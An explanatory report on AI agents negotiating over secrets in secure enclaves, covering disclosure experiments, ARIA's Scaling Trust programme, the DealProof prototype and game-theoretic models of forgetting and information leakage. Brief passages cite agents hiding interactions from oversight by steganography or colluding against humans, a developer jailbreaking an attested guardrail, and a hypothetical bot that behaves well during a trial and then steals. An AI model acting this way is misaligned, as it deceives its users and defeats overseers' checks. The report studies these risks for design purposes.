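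It is safer for the principal to verify the attestation with ordinary software before sending any secrets, as is standard. The principal could then tell the agent to disclose everything. Bottazzi and Park write that an NDAI zone makes this the best instruction to give, but their prompt left the decision to the model. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model would follow a direct order to disclose, which may matter most to someone deploying one.

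Disclosure is also an imperfect proxy for trust. A model may believe that the enclave is secure and still save some details for a later round, especially if the buyer has not yet mentioned a price. Models also differ in how much they disclose regardless of conditions. GPT-5.2 scored 0.59 for disclosure after an explicit warning about leaks, higher than Claude Opus 4.6 scored in any scenario. Changes within one model are therefore better evidence of trust than comparisons between models. The researchers acknowledge that disclosure and security awareness may be related in a more complicated way for some models. They report no comparison of the judge's scores with human ratings, and the judge was also one of the ten sellers.

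The scores cannot be translated directly into money, because the judge counted details, which may differ greatly in value. In the NDAI model, the gains from trade are proportional to the value of the part disclosed, so a seller who disclosed 47% of an invention's value would obtain 47% of the possible gains. But a seller who disclosed 47% of the details could have disclosed much more or less of the value. If the secret is which metal withstands heat, for example, nearly all the value is in the metal's name.

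The leading models of late 2026 might behave differently, but there seems to be no published replication on them. The existing data offer weak evidence that they would. The ten models include an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and xAI, and in all three pairs the newer model responded more favourably to a passing attestation. But Google's two models also differ in size, and the recent Kimi K2.5 disclosed slightly less after the check passed.

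### Sealed talks cannot be scored

A natural next step would be to repeat the experiment in a real enclave with real attestations. But Bottazzi and Park point out that they could not then measure disclosure, because a real NDAI zone is designed to hide the seller's reply from outsiders. They leave this problem open.

This problem affects users as well as researchers. If an inventor's agent behaved like GPT-4o, which often said nothing useful after a successful check, the inventor would see only a series of failed negotiations and could not tell whether the agent was at fault or the buyers were uninterested. The company that supplied the agent would have no transcripts to help it find the fault.

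Developers can test agents on fictional inventions outside the enclave, as this experiment did. These tests help compare models, but they can't measure how often an agent fails on real secrets or against opponents who have learned its weaknesses. A judge could instead run inside the enclave and release only a score. But Jin and colleagues warned that a developer might jailbreak an attested guardrail and then advertise the proof as evidence of safety. A disclosure score would likewise need protection against a seller's agent that tailors its writing to get a better score.

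### ARIA's Scaling Trust programme

ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) sets out the largest building effort described here, a £49.8 million British programme to develop tools that let AI agents deal securely with one another when neither side trusts the other. ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a public research funder that also paid for the NDAI zone experiment.

ARIA's programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), includes "verifiable forgetting" among the new kinds of contract ARIA hopes to enable. Agents would agree on what a recipient may keep, for how long and under what conditions, and cryptographic methods would prove that the recipient complied. In the thesis's example, a loan applicant shows a lender their financial history and can know that it is deleted after the decision. An attestation alone can't justify that certainty. Verifiable forgetting is also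 broader than conditional deletion. The same kind of contract could require a party to keep a record for a minimum period, which would help an auditor.

ARIA divides a negotiating agent's work into four parts: working out what its user wants, negotiating, choosing or designing a secure protocol, and reporting back. For the report, software would turn a trace of the agent's actions into a "succinct convincing statement" that the user can inspect and verify. One proposed reporting tool, a "Security Auditor", would check whether software correctly implements a protocol, but not whether an agent revealed its user's limit or fixed prices.

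The call lists another tool that could help with disputes, a language for contracts that cover verification, dispute resolution and logging. But ARIA expects to focus mostly on negotiation and protocol design. On a more recent funding page for *Scaling Trust*, ARIA does ask for "verifiable reporting", alongside tools for the other three tasks. The thesis lists how regulators would fit in among its unanswered questions.

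The thesis also recognises that agents could use steganography, the hiding of one message inside another, to conceal their interactions from oversight. It warns that teaching agents cryptography might enable malicious actors or unaligned agents to "collude and cartelise against humans". ARIA proposes a Challenge Oversight Board with members from universities, industry and civil society, but the board would only rule on changes to the programme's competitions.

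Those competitions will take place in the Arena. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme page, this will be a physical site in the UK where agents run organisations in a small economy. The agents will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products, while red teams earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses. The launch was planned for the third quarter of 2026 but is now due in early 2027. The initial prize pool is £8 million.

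Under the scoring plan in the call, agents earn points for completing their tasks and obeying their security policies, with cost and versatility as secondary measures. An agent would earn no points for leaving a record that an outsider could check, unless its policy required one. The Arena could still provide some of the evidence that is unavailable from a sealed deployment. The organisers plan to build logging tools, and if these record complete conversations, researchers could see whether a deal failed because an agent disclosed too little. The scores might also show a trade-off between secrecy and task completion, since an agent that says nothing will leak no secrets but complete few tasks.

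### DealProof and the limits of a prototype

Independent developers have begun to build smaller systems. *DealProof* is an open-source prototype in which two agents, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, negotiate the sale of a dataset. Its README cites the NDAI work as a motivation. The negotiation program runs in an Intel TDX enclave, which can protect an entire virtual machine. In the README's demonstration, the buyer has a budget of $1,000 and the seller has a minimum of $600. The seller opens at $840, and they settle on $730 in the third round.

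If the agents agree, the enclave computes a hash of the price, the terms, the dataset's fingerprint and some other records, and the processor signs an attestation containing that hash. On real hardware, the attestation is good evidence of the deal's terms. Developers can also run the system on simulated hardware, but the attestations it produces then prove nothing to an outsider.

The design doesn't support the README's further claim that the attestation proves the negotiation was private. Both agents call Anthropic's external API, so their instructions and messages leave the enclave, including the buyer's budget and the seller's minimum, which the agents need to bargain. An attestation of the program inside the enclave doesn't cover what happens to this text on Anthropic's servers.

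Contrary to the README, the attestation does not prove that the data was what the seller claimed. The seller divides the dataset into chunks and submits a hash of each, plus a combined hash, and the enclave checks that these hashes are consistent. The hashes commit the seller to one dataset, so the buyer can later detect a substitution. But the enclave can do this check without seeing the data, so a seller could hash a file of random numbers, describe it as medical records and pass.

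*DealProof* is more open to inspection than an NDAI zone. It returns the full transcript, including the agents' stated reasoning, and stores the results in a database. After a successful deal, it calls Claude again to check for broken price limits or signs of collusion, although the deal still goes through if this audit fails to run. The agents keep memories of completed deals and use them in later negotiations. The README does not describe any deletion when talks fail, and the enclave attests only to agreements. A principal could use the transcript to find out why an agent overpaid, but an inventor would have no assurance that a buyer who walked away had not kept the secret.

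Another prototype, Sealed Trade, is at an earlier stage. Its developer writes in *The problem no one names* that the agents still run on the user's side, which leaves the negotiation messages visible, and that the next milestone is to move the agents into enclaves.

### Anthropic and Opaque

If a model provider ran its model in an enclave, a system like DealProof could protect its messages throughout. Press reports from October 2026 suggest that Anthropic is acquiring some of the necessary expertise. *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought Opaque, whose technology lets AI systems use sensitive data while hardware protects it. "Bought" may be too strong, because *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得* (三村, 2026) describes Anthropic as taking in the team while Opaque moves to close down. *IA et informatique confidentielle* (LeMagIT,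 2026) reports that Anthropic intends to use confidential computing, the industry's name for processing data in enclaves, to make agents' workflows more secure.

Opaque's work is also relevant to auditing. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that Opaque's platform used enclaves and attestations to show that the company could not read customers' data. The platform also generated signed evidence for use with several security standards, European data-protection law and the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. 三村 adds that Opaque had a system called TRACE for verifying the behaviour of AI agents. A regulator could use such evidence to check how a system handled data without reading the data, but it is much harder to certify that a price is fair or a bargain honest.

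Anthropic faces a similar conflict between secrecy and oversight with its corporate customers. Some want it to retain none of their data, but without monitoring it is hard to detect misuse, such as a criminal using a customer's stolen credentials. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announces a compromise in which the data needed to detect misuse stays in cloud storage that the customer controls. This suits a company protecting its own information. In a negotiation, however, the messages also contain the other side's secrets. If the investor were the customer, the inventor's disclosure would end up in the investor's storage.

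## Agents that can forget or disclose on condition: three models of bargaining

The NDAI protocol protects an inventor by erasing what the investor's agent saw if there is no deal. Researchers have also studied forgetting in markets for documents, in price-setting and in haggling. Others have instead proposed that a party disclose a secret only to a counterpart that has bound itself not to misuse it. If such commitments can be enforced, the parties may not need to delete anything.

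### The Information Bazaar

The idea of a buyer who reads first and then either pays or forgets predates the NDAI paper. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, using a simulated market called the Information Bazaar. Vendor agents sold passages from 725 research papers about language models, at an average price of about $10 in play money. The researchers prepared 110 questions for the buyer agents.

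1. The buyer's agent posts a question and a maximum budget on a bulletin board.
2. Vendor agents reply with priced offers, each containing the whole passage.
3. The buyer's software ranks up to 50 passages and gives the best three to a language model, which reads them and decides what to buy.
4. The market erases the rejected passages from the agent's memory. The agent may ask follow-up questions, and then writes an answer using only what it bought.

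A language model had written each question to fit one passage, the "gold passage", so the researchers knew which purchase was best. In one experiment, they offered models the gold passage and two alternatives, and compared buyers who could read the passages with buyers who saw only the paper and section titles. Reading raised the share of purchases consisting of the gold passage alone by about 18 percentage points for Llama 2, 17 for GPT-4 and 5 for GPT-3.5. Most of Llama 2's gain came from buying fewer extra passages. The share of cases in which it bought the gold passage with something else fell by 13 points, so it bought the gold passage only about 5 points more often overall.

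Inspection also improved the final answers. Agents running on Llama 2 answered questions with and without it, and GPT-4 judged which answer was better. For the same spending, the agents that could inspect won more often, especially when they spent a lot. Without inspection, the answers stopped improving after an agent had spent $50. Two people checked 50 of the verdicts and agreed with GPT-4 about as often as with each other. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of inspection, because a real vendor would usually offer at least a summary or a sample. The models also date from 2023, so the sizes of the effects are weak evidence about current agents.

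The Bazaar used no secure hardware, and the forgetting was a step in the simulation's code. Rahaman and colleagues assume that the marketplace acts as a "market regulator" that controls the buyers' agents. In a real version, vendors would have to trust the operator, who could read every passage and see every refusal. The operator could also keep a log for an auditor, as long as no buyer could read it.

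The simulation could easily make agents forget because a language model retains nothing between calls unless software includes the earlier information in the next one. Many agents now have long-term memory, which an operator would also have to clear. *FSFM* (2026), a paper on selective forgetting, observes that designers have mostly treated such memory as a store that should keep everything indefinitely.

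### A pill for forgetting

Schlegel and Sun treat forgetting as a move in a game. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories and suggest that an enclave could do the same for an AI agent.

Game theorists describe what a player knows using information sets, which are groups of situations the player can't tell apart. Suppose an inventor's secret is one of four metals. An investor who has heard the name can distinguish four situations and act differently in each. The pill puts all four in one information set, so the investor must act the same way whichever metal it was. Schlegel and Sun call this a coarsening of the information sets. In their model, players remember that they took the pill but can't recover what it erased, and the other players see them take it. The last condition matters because forgetting changes other people's behaviour only if they know about it.

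In one example, an American agent wants to sell the KGB a list of other agents' names. The KGB deposits the payment with an intermediary and holds the seller while it checks the list. If it rejects the list, it gets its money back only after taking the pill. This is close to the NDAI protocol, except that after a sale the KGB can make the seller take the pill too, so that the seller can't sell the list again. Resale doesn't arise in the NDAI model, which has only one investor.

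### The forgetful monopolist

Forgetting can also help someone who has no secret to sell. Schlegel and Sun credit this example to the computer engineer Wei Dai. A pharmacist meets the same customer on two consecutive days. The customer wants at most one dose a day, can't store it, and values it equally on both days. The pharmacist knows only that this value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The pharmacist also has a large stock that costs nothing to supply.

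A pharmacist who remembers the customer will raise the price for anyone who bought on the first day. Customers expect this, and some hold back to look poorer than they are. In equilibrium, the pharmacist charges 0.30 on the first day, and only customers with a value of at least 0.60 buy. On the second day they face a price of 0.60, while everyone else still faces 0.30. A customer whose value is exactly 0.60 gains 0.30 either way, by buying on the first day or by waiting for the second. Overall, 40% of customers pay 0.90 across the two days and another 30% pay 0.30 once, which gives an average revenue of

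0.4 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.45.

A pharmacist who forgets the customer overnight charges 0.50 each day. Customers have no reason to hold back, so half of them buy twice, and revenue rises to 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.50.

The customers pay for this. Working through their choices gives the following changes.

| Customer's value | Purchases if the pharmacist remembers | Purchases if the pharmacist forgets | Customer's loss from forgetting |
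|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | None | None | None |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Second day at 0.30 | None | Up to 0.20 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | Second day at 0.30 | Both days at 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Above 0.6 | 0.30, then 0.60 | Both days at 0.50 | 0.10 |

No customer gains. Their average benefit falls by 0.075, from 0.325 to 0.25, while the pharmacist gains 0.05, so the total value of the trade falls from 0.775 to 0.75. Schlegel and Sun list this kind of situation among those in which forgetting makes the outcome more efficient, but by their own numbers it makes the outcome less efficient.

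Taylor and Wagman (2008) found the same pattern in *Who Benefits from Online Privacy?*, which models a monopolist whose customers can opt out of being recognised. If opting out is free, every customer opts out and the monopolist's profit is highest. All the customers would be better off if opting out cost them something. Deleting customers' personal data can therefore hurt them, even though it appears to protect them.

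The pharmacist doesn't need to forget, either. A binding promise to charge 0.50 on both days would earn the same revenue, and the pharmacist could keep the sales records. Schlegel and Sun present forgetting in this example as a substitute for commitment.

### Haggling without a clock

In another example, a buyer would pay up to $12,000 for a rug that the vendor values at $2,000. The vendor asks for $10,000 and the buyer offers $4,000. Each suspects that the other may never compromise, so even flexible bargainers pretend to be stubborn and wait. Schlegel and Sun take this model from the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul.

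Whoever gives in gains $2,000, and the other party gains $8,000. If waiting erodes the value of a deal at a rate β, delay costs a party $2,000β per unit of time, while its expected gain from waiting is $6,000 times the rate at which the other side gives in. Both are willing to keep waiting only if these amounts are equal, so each gives in at a rate of β/3. Each flexible party then gains $2,000 on average, the same as if it had given in immediately. A prompt sale would have gained the two of them $10,000 together.

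If the buyer takes a pill that continually erases any memory of how long the haggling has lasted, every moment looks the same to the buyer. A buyer who would refuse $10,000 now would refuse it at any other time, and a vendor who sees this has no reason to wait. The vendor accepts $4,000 at once. The buyer gains $8,000, and the vendor is no worse off than before.

Forgetting doesn't always speed up agreement. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (Wittbrodt, 2025) studies a negotiator who can't tell how close the deadline is. This negotiator can credibly refuse a last-minute ultimatum, which gives it bargaining power. If both sides are patient, some equilibria have immediate agreement on either side's terms, but another has delay and sometimes no deal. Suppose the side making the offers would gain $8,000 from its preferred deal and $2,000 from the alternative. In the equilibrium with delay, the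 forgetful side accepts the offer that is worse for it with probability 2,000/8,000, or one quarter, so three quarters of negotiations continue past the first round. Delay is harder to sustain when the parties can adjust the price in small steps.

Wittbrodt also proves that this forgetful negotiator behaves exactly like one who chooses in advance a rule for accepting offers and applies it at every stage, as a union's bargaining committee with a standing mandate does. The committee can keep full minutes, so its bargaining power doesn't depend on destroying information.

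These predictions assume that players find their best strategies, which may be unrealistic for forgetful players. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that finding the best strategy is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. On the paper's test problems, a leading commercial solver failed on all but tiny instances. Faster methods found good strategies but could not guarantee that they were the best.

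### Who loses when a negotiator forgets

A company that shows interest in buying a smaller one may drive up the target's share price and make the takeover too expensive. Schlegel and Sun suggest that negotiators could avoid this by remembering the talks only while they are negotiating. The buyer would benefit, but shareholders who sold at the old price in the meantime would lose.

In a similar example, an incumbent company forgets whether a competitor has just entered its market or has been there for years. Entering normally signals that the newcomer expects to win the main part of the market, since entry would otherwise not be worth the cost. An incumbent that can't remember the entry can't respond to this signal. In one resulting equilibrium, the incumbent keeps the main market and the newcomer stays out.

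Forgetting can also protect people from threats. In one of the paper's examples, a mafia kills business owners who offer too little, to frighten the owners it deals with next. If all the owners publicly took the pill together, the mafia could not build a reputation by killing, and it would accept small payments. An owner who took the pill alone would gain nothing, because the mafia would still want to frighten the others.

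Reputation enables bad conduct, but it also deters it. Suppose an inventor makes up heat test results, and the investor's agent notices and leaves. An NDAI zone would then erase the evidence of the attempted fraud, and the inventor could try it again with another investor.

*Memory and markets* (Kovbasiuk and Spagnolo, 2024) examines how long a market should keep records about sellers whose quality changes over time. If average quality is low, keeping all records forever eventually stops trade, and deleting some can sustain it. The best policy in the model keeps positive records for a short time and negative ones for a long but limited time. Conditional deletion does nearly the reverse, since successful deals leave a document and records of failed negotiations are deleted immediately.

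How forgetting affects an agent's conduct depends on what it forgets. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) describes an investment bot that a customer, Alice, can first try for free. If the bot remembers whether the trial is over, it will behave well during the trial and then steal Alice's money, so Alice refuses to deal with it. If it can't remember, any attempt to cheat might fall within the trial and be caught, so it has reason to behave well throughout, which benefits both. Alice can still see what this bot does, whereas in an NDAI zone the evidence itself disappears.

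### Disclosing on condition

Schlegel and Sun also apply their pill to war. Countries may fight because each hides its strength, so they disagree about who would win. If each sent a general to inspect the other's weapons, they could settle the dispute according to the likely outcome of a war, provided the generals then forgot what they had seen. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) had already proposed a way to solve a similar problem without anyone having to forget anything.

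In their example, one country offers to divide a disputed territory, and the other can accept or go to war. The second country may be strong or weak, and either way its defences have a vulnerability that inspectors would discover if they measured its strength. For illustration, suppose the territory is worth 1, a strong country would win with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

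- A strong country expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war, and a weak one expects 0.2.
- If the first country thinks its opponent is probably weak (in this case, if it puts the chance of strength below two thirds), its best offer is 0.2. A strong opponent refuses, and they fight.
- The strong country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors. The first country would raise its offer to 0.6, no better than war, and would then attack the weak point. The strong country therefore keeps its secret.
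- Now suppose the strong country admits inspectors only if the first country has committed itself to offering 0.7 and leaving the weak point alone. They avoid war, and each ends up 0.1 better off, with 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.6 and 0.2.

In the general result, any number of players each submit a device, such as a computer program, that can inspect the others' devices before deciding what to disclose and how to act. An outcome can then be an equilibrium if it is feasible and gives every player at least as much as they could get if the others punished them and withheld their own secrets. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse.

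In the proof, each device discloses its player's information and carries out the agreed plan if all the other devices are the expected ones. If one player submits a different device, the other players' devices share their secrets only among themselves and punish that player, so nobody gains by deviating.

Conditional disclosure is not always necessary. If the strong country could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, it would do so, and others would infer that a country that refused was weak. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that conditional disclosure matters when a player can't separate the fact worth proving from a fact that others could exploit. The heat-resistant metal is an extreme case, because the name the investor wants to check is also what the investor could steal.

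### What the players must be able to verify

The result requires each player to be able to confirm that disclosed information is true and that the device it inspected controls the other player's behaviour. In a later version of the work, *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) add that sharing a program's code may expose the secrets the program is supposed to protect. They suggest keeping the code for strategy separate from the private data.

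Attestation could help by identifying the program that is running. But if the program is a neural network, its commitments may be encoded in billions of numbers that the other side can't interpret. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents could read each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated. A short conventional program that limits what the network can do would be easier to inspect.

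The simple rule in the proof is also brittle, because it treats any unfamiliar device as hostile, even one that would have behaved identically. The paper therefore constructs a program that simulates how the others would respond to it and cooperates if they would. Since they may be simulating it in turn, at each level of simulation the program cooperates with a small probability ε without running the full check, which eventually ends the chain of simulations. A cheat can exploit this, but gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when ε = 0.01.

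"Efficient" here also refers only to the players' payoffs. For example, two firms might compete in an all-pay auction, where both pay their bids and the higher bidder wins. Each firm's valuation of the prize is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the ordinary equilibrium, each firm bids half the square of its valuation, so together they pay 1/3 on average. With conditional disclosure, they could reveal their valuations, after which the firm with the lower one would bid nothing and the other would bid a tiny amount. Both firms would expect to do better, but a seller relying on those bids would receive almost nothing. (If the bids represent wasted effort, as in some lobbying contests, the saving could be a real benefit.) A regulator who obtained the firms' programs might find the arrangement in the code.

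### Does bargaining still need deletion?

In the war example, the first country permanently knows the weak point. Its commitment not to attack that point protects the other country, so both could keep complete records of the inspection. Conditional disclosure can therefore make a secret safe to share without deleting it afterwards.

However, the commitment has to cover every harmful use of the secret and last as long as the secret matters. Once the investor learned the name of the metal, it would have to be impossible for them to use it without paying. A program could bind the investor's agent, but it doesn't control the investor's laboratories, employees or any future owners. The commitment would also have to cover research on chemically related metals, which Arrow thought no patent law could fully police. Erasing the name, by contrast, has to work only once and in one place, and nobody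 has to watch the investor afterward.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also use deletion in one suggested implementation of their scheme. The agents would place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies could read each other's full code but take no outside action. The copies would report only the results that the devices allowed. If a copy tried to send out anything another agent's device had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents. Because deletion is a response to attempted cheating, an honest negotiation that failed would not trigger it. A record could therefore be kept, although whoever held it would have both sides' code and secrets.

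The case for deletion is weakest when a negotiator only needs to bind itself. The pharmacist could publish a price and the rug buyer could adopt a fixed limit, and an auditor could check whether they had kept to them. The case for deletion is strongest for secrets like the metal's name, which the other side could exploit in ways that are hard to list or detect. The example of the two countries falls in between, because an attack on the weak point would be easy to see, but only after the damage was done. A government that had promised not to attack might also be replaced by one that still had the inspectors' report.

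## What a concluded or failed deal reveals about the secret inputs

After the talks, each principal knows the price, or that there was no deal, as well as the instructions it gave its own agent. From these it can often work out part of the other side's secret. This outcome leakage would occur even if the hardware were flawless and the transcript were completely deleted.

### What a price reveals

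Under one simple bargaining rule, each side reports its reserve price (the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept), and they trade at the midpoint. If the buyer reports 100 and pays 80, the buyer can work out that the seller reported 60, because (100 + 60)/2 = 80. The seller can work out the buyer's 100 in the same way. An outsider who sees only the price learns that the two reports add up to 160.

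The system in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* also settles at a midpoint, but it uses the midpoint of the last two offers, once they are nearly equal. Both sides have already seen these offers, so neither learns anything new from the midpoint.

In the NDAI model, the inventor receives a share θ of the invention's value ω, so anyone who sees the price P and knows θ can compute ω = P/θ. With θ = 0.75, a price of 0.6 means the invention is worth 0.8. The investor has just bought the invention and gains nothing from this calculation, but a competitor might. Since θ = (1 + α₀)/2, the competitor could also work out that the outside option α₀ is 0.5, and that the inventor would have earned 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 alone.

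A competitor who doesn't know θ learns less. In the model, θ always lies between 1/2 and 1, so the invention is worth between one and two times the price. The model also caps value at 1, so an invention sold for 0.6 is worth between 0.6 and 1.

The price also reveals less about inventions worth more than the enclave can protect. With a security limit of 0.4, every inventor whose invention is worth more than the limit sells the same amount for 0.3, so that price shows only that the whole invention is worth at least 0.4.

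### What a failure reveals

Suppose the investor caps its agent's budget at 0.6 and the inventor's agent insists on its full share, 0.75ω, where ω is the invention's value. The budget covers this share only if ω is at most 0.8. If the talks fail, and nothing else could have caused the failure, the investor learns that ω is greater than 0.8.

One bit of information halves the range of equally likely possibilities. This failure cuts the range to a fifth, so it reveals log₂5, or about 2.3 bits. It also raises the expected value of the invention from 0.5 to 0.9. An investor looking for a heat-resistant metal could now justify spending much more on its own search, even though the enclave has erased the metal's name.

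The inference is weaker if agents sometimes fail at random. When Stephenson and colleagues add errors to their model, the investor's agent offers too little half the time, whatever the invention is worth. A failure known to come from such an error carries no information about ω, but the investor sees only that the talks failed and has to weigh both explanations. The table shows what the investor can conclude with a budget of 0.6, where the bits measure how far the failure shifts its beliefs about ω.

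| Chance that an affordable deal fails at random | Probability that ω exceeds 0.8, after a failure | Bits revealed by the failure | Share of negotiations that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 2.32 | 80% |
| 10% | 71% | 0.89 | 72% |
| 50% | 33% | 0.07 | 40% |

At the model's error rate of 50%, a failure reveals almost nothing, but half of the affordable deals are lost.

The inventor's agent could instead avoid such failures by accepting any offer better than the outside option. With α₀ = 0.5, no inventor can earn more than 0.5 alone, so all of them would gain from accepting 0.6, and a budget of 0.6 would never cause a failure.

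However, an investor who expected this flexibility could set a lower budget. With a budget of 0.5, the investor could still buy every invention, and its average payoff would rise from 0.125 with an ample budget to 0.167. Stephenson and colleagues discuss such low budgets in an appendix as a way for the investor to commit to paying less. They suggest that the inventor could respond by disclosing less, or that the two sides could inspect the budget beforehand. An agent that holds out for its full share protects the inventor's price, but its refusals reveal more.

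### Asking again with a different budget

A party that can try again with different limits may learn much more than one failure reveals. The *Device-Native* system makes this easy because, before bargaining, the two agents use a secure computation to check whether the buyer's maximum is at least as high as the seller's minimum. The check returns only yes or no. Suppose the seller's minimum is $67, and the buyer knows only that it lies between $0 and $100.

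1. The buyer enters a maximum of $50. The answer is no, so the seller's minimum is above $50.
2. The buyer enters $75. The answer is yes, so the minimum is at most $75.
3. The buyer enters $62.50. The answer is no.
4. The buyer enters $68.75. The answer is yes, so the minimum lies between $62.50 and $68.75.

This method, called bisection, halves the range with each check, so seven checks leave an uncertainty of less than a dollar. A check takes about 0.12 seconds on a fast device, and the protocol as described does not stop a buyer from abandoning a session and starting a new one with a different maximum.

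An NDAI zone is harder to probe because an investor whose agent reaches a deal has bought the invention. An investor who doesn't want to buy can learn only from failed deals, and a series of failures at rising budgets reveals no more than the one failure at the highest budget. This protection would disappear if each deal needed the principal's final approval, which a company might reasonably want as a safeguard against a careless agent. The investor could then see that its agent had reached a deal, decline it and return with a lower budget.

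Random errors also hide less when the negotiation is repeated. Suppose half of the affordable deals fail at random, and an investor with a budget of 0.6 fails four times in a row. If ω were below 0.8, the chance of four straight failures would be only 1 in 16. The failures therefore raise the probability that ω exceeds 0.8 from 20% to 80%.

The obvious defence is to limit the number of sessions, but honest parties sometimes need more than one. In the same example, half of the affordable deals are completed with one session and about 94% with four. A waiting period has a similar drawback. With a month's wait between sessions, seven checks would take six months, but an inventor whose first session failed by mistake would also lose a month.

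Either rule requires the enclave, or someone else, to keep a count of earlier sessions. Complete deletion would erase that count, and an investor could evade it anyway by returning under another name. Stephenson and colleagues leave repeated dealings to future work.

### Coarse prices and random offers

The parties could reveal less to outsiders by rounding the price. Suppose the NDAI agents, with θ = 0.75, may use only five prices: 0.075, 0.225, 0.375, 0.525 and 0.675. Each is the correct price for the middle of one fifth of the range of values, so an outsider learns only which fifth contains the invention's value.

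If both sides accept any price that leaves them better off than no deal, deals now fail when ω is below 0.075 or between 0.15 and 0.225. These ranges cover 15% of all inventions, but those inventions are among the least valuable, and the lost gains are only about 3% of the total. A failure now suggests that the invention is worth little, which is less useful to a competitor than learning that it is worth a great deal.

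Rounding the price doesn't help if the other side can watch the offers. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose agent negotiates a health insurance premium with a secret budget of $3,000. The agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The shrinking steps suggest a limit near $3,000, even if a zero-knowledge proof protects the budget itself.

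Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000. The buyer's offers followed a fixed formula, rising from the opening offer towards the budget as the deadline approached. Three machine-learning programs estimated the budget from the offers. Their estimates were within $300, or 5% of the range, in about 82% to 83% of cases, compared with about 10% for always guessing the middle of the range.

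Rani's remedy adds a random amount to each offer, larger in early rounds than in late ones, and cuts back any offer that exceeds the budget. The programs' success rate fell to between 33% and 40%. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 97.0% to 90.4%, and they took about 1.4 times as long.

These results are better evidence than the mathematical guarantee that accompanies them. The guarantee, a form of differential privacy, limits how much likelier any sequence of offers can be under one budget than under a nearby one, apart from a small allowance for exceptions. The limit is a factor of e^ε, so a small ε means strong protection. By the paper's formula, ε is at least 28 at the noise level in the main test, which allows a factor of more than a trillion. Rani acknowledges that ε may be large and treats the measured drop as the practical indicator. The proof also assumes that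 the program caps offers at a public ceiling, but the experiment capped them at the secret budget.

An attacker that adapted to the noise improved only from 32.5% to 34.1%. But all the attackers were passive, and Rani leaves open how well the method would withstand someone who makes strategic offers to test the limit or combines evidence from many sessions. Over repeated sessions, for example, an agent's highest offer would approach its budget.

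Sealed talks have a clear advantage over open ones here because an NDAI zone hides the offers from the investor. In the *Device-Native* system, each side sees the other's offers. *Device-Native* reports an average leakage of about 14 bits in insurance negotiations, but this counts only what the cryptography exposes. The system's designers, Roy and Singh, acknowledge that quick replies and patterns of concessions can still reveal a reserve price.

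Even with an enclave, an observer who can see how long a session lasts could learn something about the secret inputs. To avoid this, the enclave could release every result at an agreed time, but deals reached quickly would then be delayed.

### Secrecy does not make agents honest

The midpoint example assumed that both sides reported their true reserve prices, but they have a reason not to. Each extra dollar the buyer reports raises the price by 50 cents, so a buyer who expects a deal would like to report less. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) points out that in this kind of bargaining, neither side knows whether a mutually acceptable price exists, because each reserve price is private.

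Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can fully solve this problem. Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation, when either valuation could be the higher. No procedure can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the item more, if both are free to walk away, both report in their own interest and nobody subsidises the deal. This holds even if an enclave runs the procedure in perfect secrecy.

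In the same year, Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out how self-interested parties would behave under the midpoint rule. To keep the numbers whole, suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $144. In the best-known equilibrium, whenever a trade is possible, the two sides report as follows:

- The buyer reports two thirds of its value, plus $12.
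- The seller reports two thirds of its cost, plus $36.

The buyer and seller trade if the buyer's report is at least as high as the seller's, which happens only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $36, a quarter of the range. As a result, 44% of the mutually beneficial deals fail. These are the deals with the least to gain, so the parties still obtain 84% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure could achieve more in this case.

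In this equilibrium, the buyer who reported $100 now values the item at $132, and the seller who reported $60 has a cost of $36. A buyer who takes the $60 report as the seller's cost overestimates it by $24. Strategic reports hide a secret only from someone who is unsure of the strategy, because a buyer who knows that the seller follows this equilibrium can reverse the formula and recover the $36 exactly.

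A failed deal reveals less when the parties bid strategically than when they bid honestly. If both sides were honest, a buyer with a value of $132 would learn from a failure that the seller's cost was above $132. That leaves one twelfth of the range of possible costs, so the buyer gains about 3.6 bits of information. In the equilibrium, sellers with costs between $96 and $132 also ask too much to reach a deal with this buyer, so the buyer learns only that the cost is above $96. That leaves a third of the range, a gain of about 1.6 bits.

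The midpoint rule has other equilibria, and some reveal much less. For example, both sides might expect to trade at $72 or not at all. Every buyer who values the item at $72 or more then reports $72, and so does every seller whose cost is $72 or less. A sale reveals only which half of the range the other side's valuation lies in, which is one bit. The parties obtain 75% of the possible gains, compared with 84% in the previous equilibrium, so in this case the extra secrecy reduces the gains fairly little.

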